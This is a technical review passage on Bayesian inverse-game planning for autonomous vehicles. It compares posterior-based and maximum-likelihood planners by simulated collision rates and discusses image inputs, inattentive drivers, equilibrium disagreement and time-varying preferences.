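Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to the driver's weight being 0 or 1, and measures the driver's steering with a standard error of 1. From an offset of 3, a driver with weight 0 doesn't steer and one with weight 1 steers $-1$. A measurement of $-1$ is $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$ times as likely under weight 1, so the probability of weight 1 rises from 50% to 62%. From an offset of 18, the predictions are 0 and $-6$, and a measurement of $-6$ makes weight 1 almost certain. From the centre of the lane, neither driver steers, so the probability stays at 50%. Both weights then fit the measurement equally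 well, and a maximum-likelihood fit may return its initial guess.

Computing the posterior over two candidate weights takes two game solutions, but continuous weights require an integral over all their possible values, and each value of $p(y\mid\theta)$ requires solving a game. The prior is usually unknown, and the posterior may have several peaks, which a mean and covariance can't describe. A particle filter can represent them, but it must solve many games during the drive.

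Liu and colleagues move this work to a training stage. They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks (an encoder and a decoder) that learns to represent data as a few hidden numbers and to reconstruct the data from them. The encoder takes a short window of observed movement and returns a normal distribution over the hidden numbers $z$. The decoder turns $z$ into cost parameters $\theta$. A game solver computes a trajectory from $\theta$, which is compared with the observed one during training. Because the solver sits between the decoder and the data, the decoder has to produce parameters that make sense in the game.

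For each observation, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid y)}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid y)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution. The first term favours hidden numbers whose game reproduces the observation. The second keeps the encoder's distribution close to $p(z)$ unless the data give a reason to depart from it. If the movement reveals little, the distribution therefore stays wide and the resulting goals look like a sample from the prior.

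The posterior can have more than one peak even though the distribution over $z$ is normal. For instance, the decoder could map negative values of one component of $z$ to left turns and positive values to driving straight on. A distribution centred on zero would then give two separate groups of goals.

The planner differentiates the equilibrium to get the gradients through the game solver that training requires. Training doesn't require labels for the drivers' true goals. The junction model took 14 hours to train on 34,600 windows of 15 steps, cut from 560 simulated encounters. While driving, the robot runs only the two networks to sample the posterior, which takes about 7 milliseconds for 1,000 samples, but it must still solve a game to plan. The posterior is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior biases the result.

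### What the posterior adds to safety

They tested the method in 1,500 simulated encounters at the junction, where the other car turned left or went straight on with equal probability. One planner groups the posterior samples into two hypotheses and minimises the robot's expected cost over both. Another uses only the most probable goal. Two planners use maximum-likelihood estimates, one starting its search at random and the other from a goal drawn from the learned prior. The last draws a goal from the prior and never updates it. The table gives collision rates for encounters in which the other car turned left.

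| Planner | Other car passes first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, expected cost | 0% | 0.86% |
| Posterior, most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Fixed draw from prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true goal. The percentages in the first column fit counts of 0, 1, 22, 21 and 23 out of 129, so the gap between the Bayesian planners and the rest is far too large to be chance. The two Bayesian planners differ by a single encounter in that column.

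When the other car passed first, the planner that used maximum-likelihood inference was hardly safer than one that guessed a goal and never updated it. Starting the search from the prior didn't help much, because the search still maximised the likelihood alone. Most of the safety gain came from using the prior in the estimate, since even the planner that reduced the posterior to a single goal had few collisions.

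When both cars arrived at almost the same time, the single-goal planner sometimes accelerated together with the other car, and then both braked. The expected-cost planner, which uses the whole distribution, had no such failures and had lower costs in these encounters. In some encounters where the other car went straight on, it was more cautious than necessary, and the single-goal planner had the lowest costs.

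The strong role of the prior also calls for caution, because the training and test encounters came from the same simulated population. The learned prior would be wrong in a town where drivers turn left more often or cut corners in ways absent from the training data, and the robot could not detect the error from an uninformative observation window.

### Adding camera images

A turn signal or the type of vehicle can reveal a driver's intention before the vehicle's movement does. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu et al., 2026) extends the autoencoder to use an image of the other vehicle as well as its trajectory. A ready-made vision network reduces the image to 768 numbers, which the encoder combines with the trajectory. A separate decoder learns to reconstruct the 768 numbers from the same hidden numbers that determine the goal, so the model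 learns which appearances go with which goals.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images, and 500 runs per method. In the first test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour stood in for turn signals. When the other car turned left and passed first, the collision rate was 0% with images and 1.57% without. In one run without images, the robot recognised the left turn too late, the game solver found no feasible plan, and the robot had to brake hard. So even a planner with a good posterior needs an emergency manoeuvre that doesn't depend on the solver.

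In the second test, 20% of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit. Cars turned left half the time. For left-turning cars, the collision rates were 0.58% with images and 1.73% without. These rates are consistent with one and three collisions in 173 runs, which is weak evidence of a difference. The robot also learns little from the image here, because seeing that a vehicle is a car raises the probability of a left turn only from 40% to 50%.

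The more convincing benefit is in comfort. Without images, the robot steered away from oncoming trucks until they had passed, because its planner allowed for the possibility that they would turn. With images, it recognised a truck immediately and stayed on course. This behaviour depends on the training data, in which no truck ever turned left. A real truck driver who ignored the height limit and turned left would be the worst case for this planner.

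### Assuming that others will yield

A game planner expects other drivers to help avoid collisions. If two cars need another 2 m of clearance, for example, each may provide 1 m at equilibrium. If the other driver is looking at a phone and doesn't react, the clearance is 1 m short. The lane-offset game has the same problem. From an offset of 18, an assistant that expects the driver to correct by the same amount steers $-6$. If the driver does nothing, the car ends at 12, while an assistant that expected no help would have reached 9.

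Chen and colleagues point out that a target is usually easier to catch when it plays worse than the model assumes. In driving, however, another driver who responds worse than the model assumes can put the robot at greater risk, because the robot's safety depends on that driver's response.

The simplest remedy is to keep updating the estimate. After one step without help from the driver, the assistant's estimate of the driver's weight falls to zero, and the assistant takes over the steering. The late ground robot in the drone experiment shows that such corrections can work on hardware. But they take time, and if a driver fails to brake, there may be no time to correct the estimate.

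A second remedy is to plan for several possibilities at once, which made the Bayesian planner safe at the junction. But those possibilities differed only in the other car's goal. In all of them, the other driver tried to keep a minimum distance, as did the simulated drivers in the test. To protect against an inattentive driver, the planner would need a hypothesis in which the driver doesn't respond, with a probability that reflects how often this happens. It also needs a hard collision constraint, since the Washington scenarios showed that a fitted conflict weight can be too small to prevent a crash, even between two cars that play the game.

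The forward-inverse framework of August 2026 takes another route. It adds to each agent's cost a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\tilde\pi_i$,

$$\lambda_i(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i\,\|\,\tilde\pi_i\big),$$

and makes the weight $\lambda_i$ larger in risky states. The best policy is then proportional to $\tilde\pi_i\,e^{-Q_i/\lambda_i}$, where $Q_i$ is the agent's expected cost-to-go. Suppose the game alone favours an input of $-6$, with $Q_i=(u+6)^2$, and the reference is a normal distribution around $-2$ with a variance of $1/2$. The average input is $-4$ when $\lambda_i=1$ and $-3$ when $\lambda_i=3$. As the risk rises, the model relies less on precise optimisation and more on the reference.

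This makes sense if people fall back on habits in tight situations. The framework's theory shows that each local game has a solution and that the weight changes smoothly with the planned trajectory, but it does not guarantee that people will follow the reference. The reference policy is also built from the inferred costs, around a trajectory that starts from demonstrations, so it can share their errors.

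### Disagreement about who goes first

Even with perfect estimates of everyone's costs, the robot can choose a different equilibrium from the other driver. At the junction, there is one equilibrium in which the robot goes first and another in which the other driver does, and they crash if each follows the one in which it goes first.

A posterior over weights doesn't account for this risk, because the solver returns one trajectory for each set of weights. The failures in which both cars accelerated and then braked together look similar, and hedging between goals removed them. That result supports caution when both cars arrive at once, but the test involved uncertainty about the other car's goal, not about which car would go first. Replanning may not make the cars agree on an order either, since a warm start tends to keep each solver on the order it already has.

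A more direct remedy is to treat the order as another unknown. Geiger and Straehle's merge model estimates a probability for each merging order, although they tested it as a predictor, not a planner. With the junction costs above, a robot that used such estimates would go first only if it estimated at least an 82% chance that the other car would wait.

### Weights that change during the encounter

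The loop treats the other agents' weights as constant over the buffer, but people's weights may change. A driver stuck behind a hesitant robot can lose patience and accept a smaller gap, or notice that the robot always stops and start to take advantage of it. The estimate then describes the driver as they were a second ago. Five steps after the change, half the data in a ten-step buffer still come from before it. With a shorter buffer, the estimate adapts faster but is noisier.

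Chen and colleagues assume constant weights. They report that replanning copes with slow changes but that sudden changes of strategy are a weakness. As a remedy, they propose tracking the uncertainty of the inference, which they leave to future work. The forward-inverse framework uses a neural network to set the weights from the agents' recent movements and the map, so a driver can have different weights on a ramp and on an open road. Such a network can learn changes that its demonstrations contain. If the demonstrations show only people driving among people, they include no examples of how people behave once they have worked out what the robot does.

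A driver whose preferences seem to have changed may instead have changed their beliefs. For example, a driver who first expects the robot to go and then sees it hesitate may speed up without any change in their cost weights. To represent this, Khan and colleagues' level-2 model would also need to model how people revise their beliefs.

### Whether better estimates give better driving

The 2022 ramp merge gives the clearest comparison because the two planners that infer preferences choose the robot's inputs using the same game, with all constraints, and differ only in their estimates. With seven cars, including the inequalities in the fit reduced the error in the estimated preferences from 1.93 to 0.46. The prediction error hardly changed, but collisions fell from seven to one. Liu and colleagues call the safety gain statistically significant, though a two-sided exact test on these counts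 alone gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The robot's cost did not improve significantly. It was not significantly higher with either set of estimates than when the robot knew the true preferences. The less accurate estimates were evidently good enough for efficient merging, and the extra accuracy mattered only in the most crowded encounters.

The drone results are harder to interpret. With KKT constraints, the error in the weights was 28 times as large as with the drone's own method, and each step took four times as much computation. The drone still caught the target in 96% of the simulations and needed only 1.4 seconds longer on average, but either the larger error or the extra computation could explain this small difference.

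Prediction error was an even poorer guide to success. With a horizon of 10 steps, the drone's predictions had the smallest average error, 1.36 mm, but the horizon was too short for it to catch the target. With 20 steps, the average error was 8.07 mm and the drone caught the target. Errors over different horizons aren't directly comparable, because the near future is easier to predict.

The largest safety gain, a drop in collisions from about 17% of encounters to below 1%, came from a better estimate of where the other car was going. The unknowns in the ramp merge were similar, namely preferred lanes and speeds. In simulation, inferring what other drivers want to do has therefore improved driving as well as prediction. There is much less evidence for finer trade-offs, such as how much a driver values comfort over saving time. A direct test would have one planner merge with human drivers in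 a coupled simulator, using true, estimated and deliberately distorted weights in separate trials.
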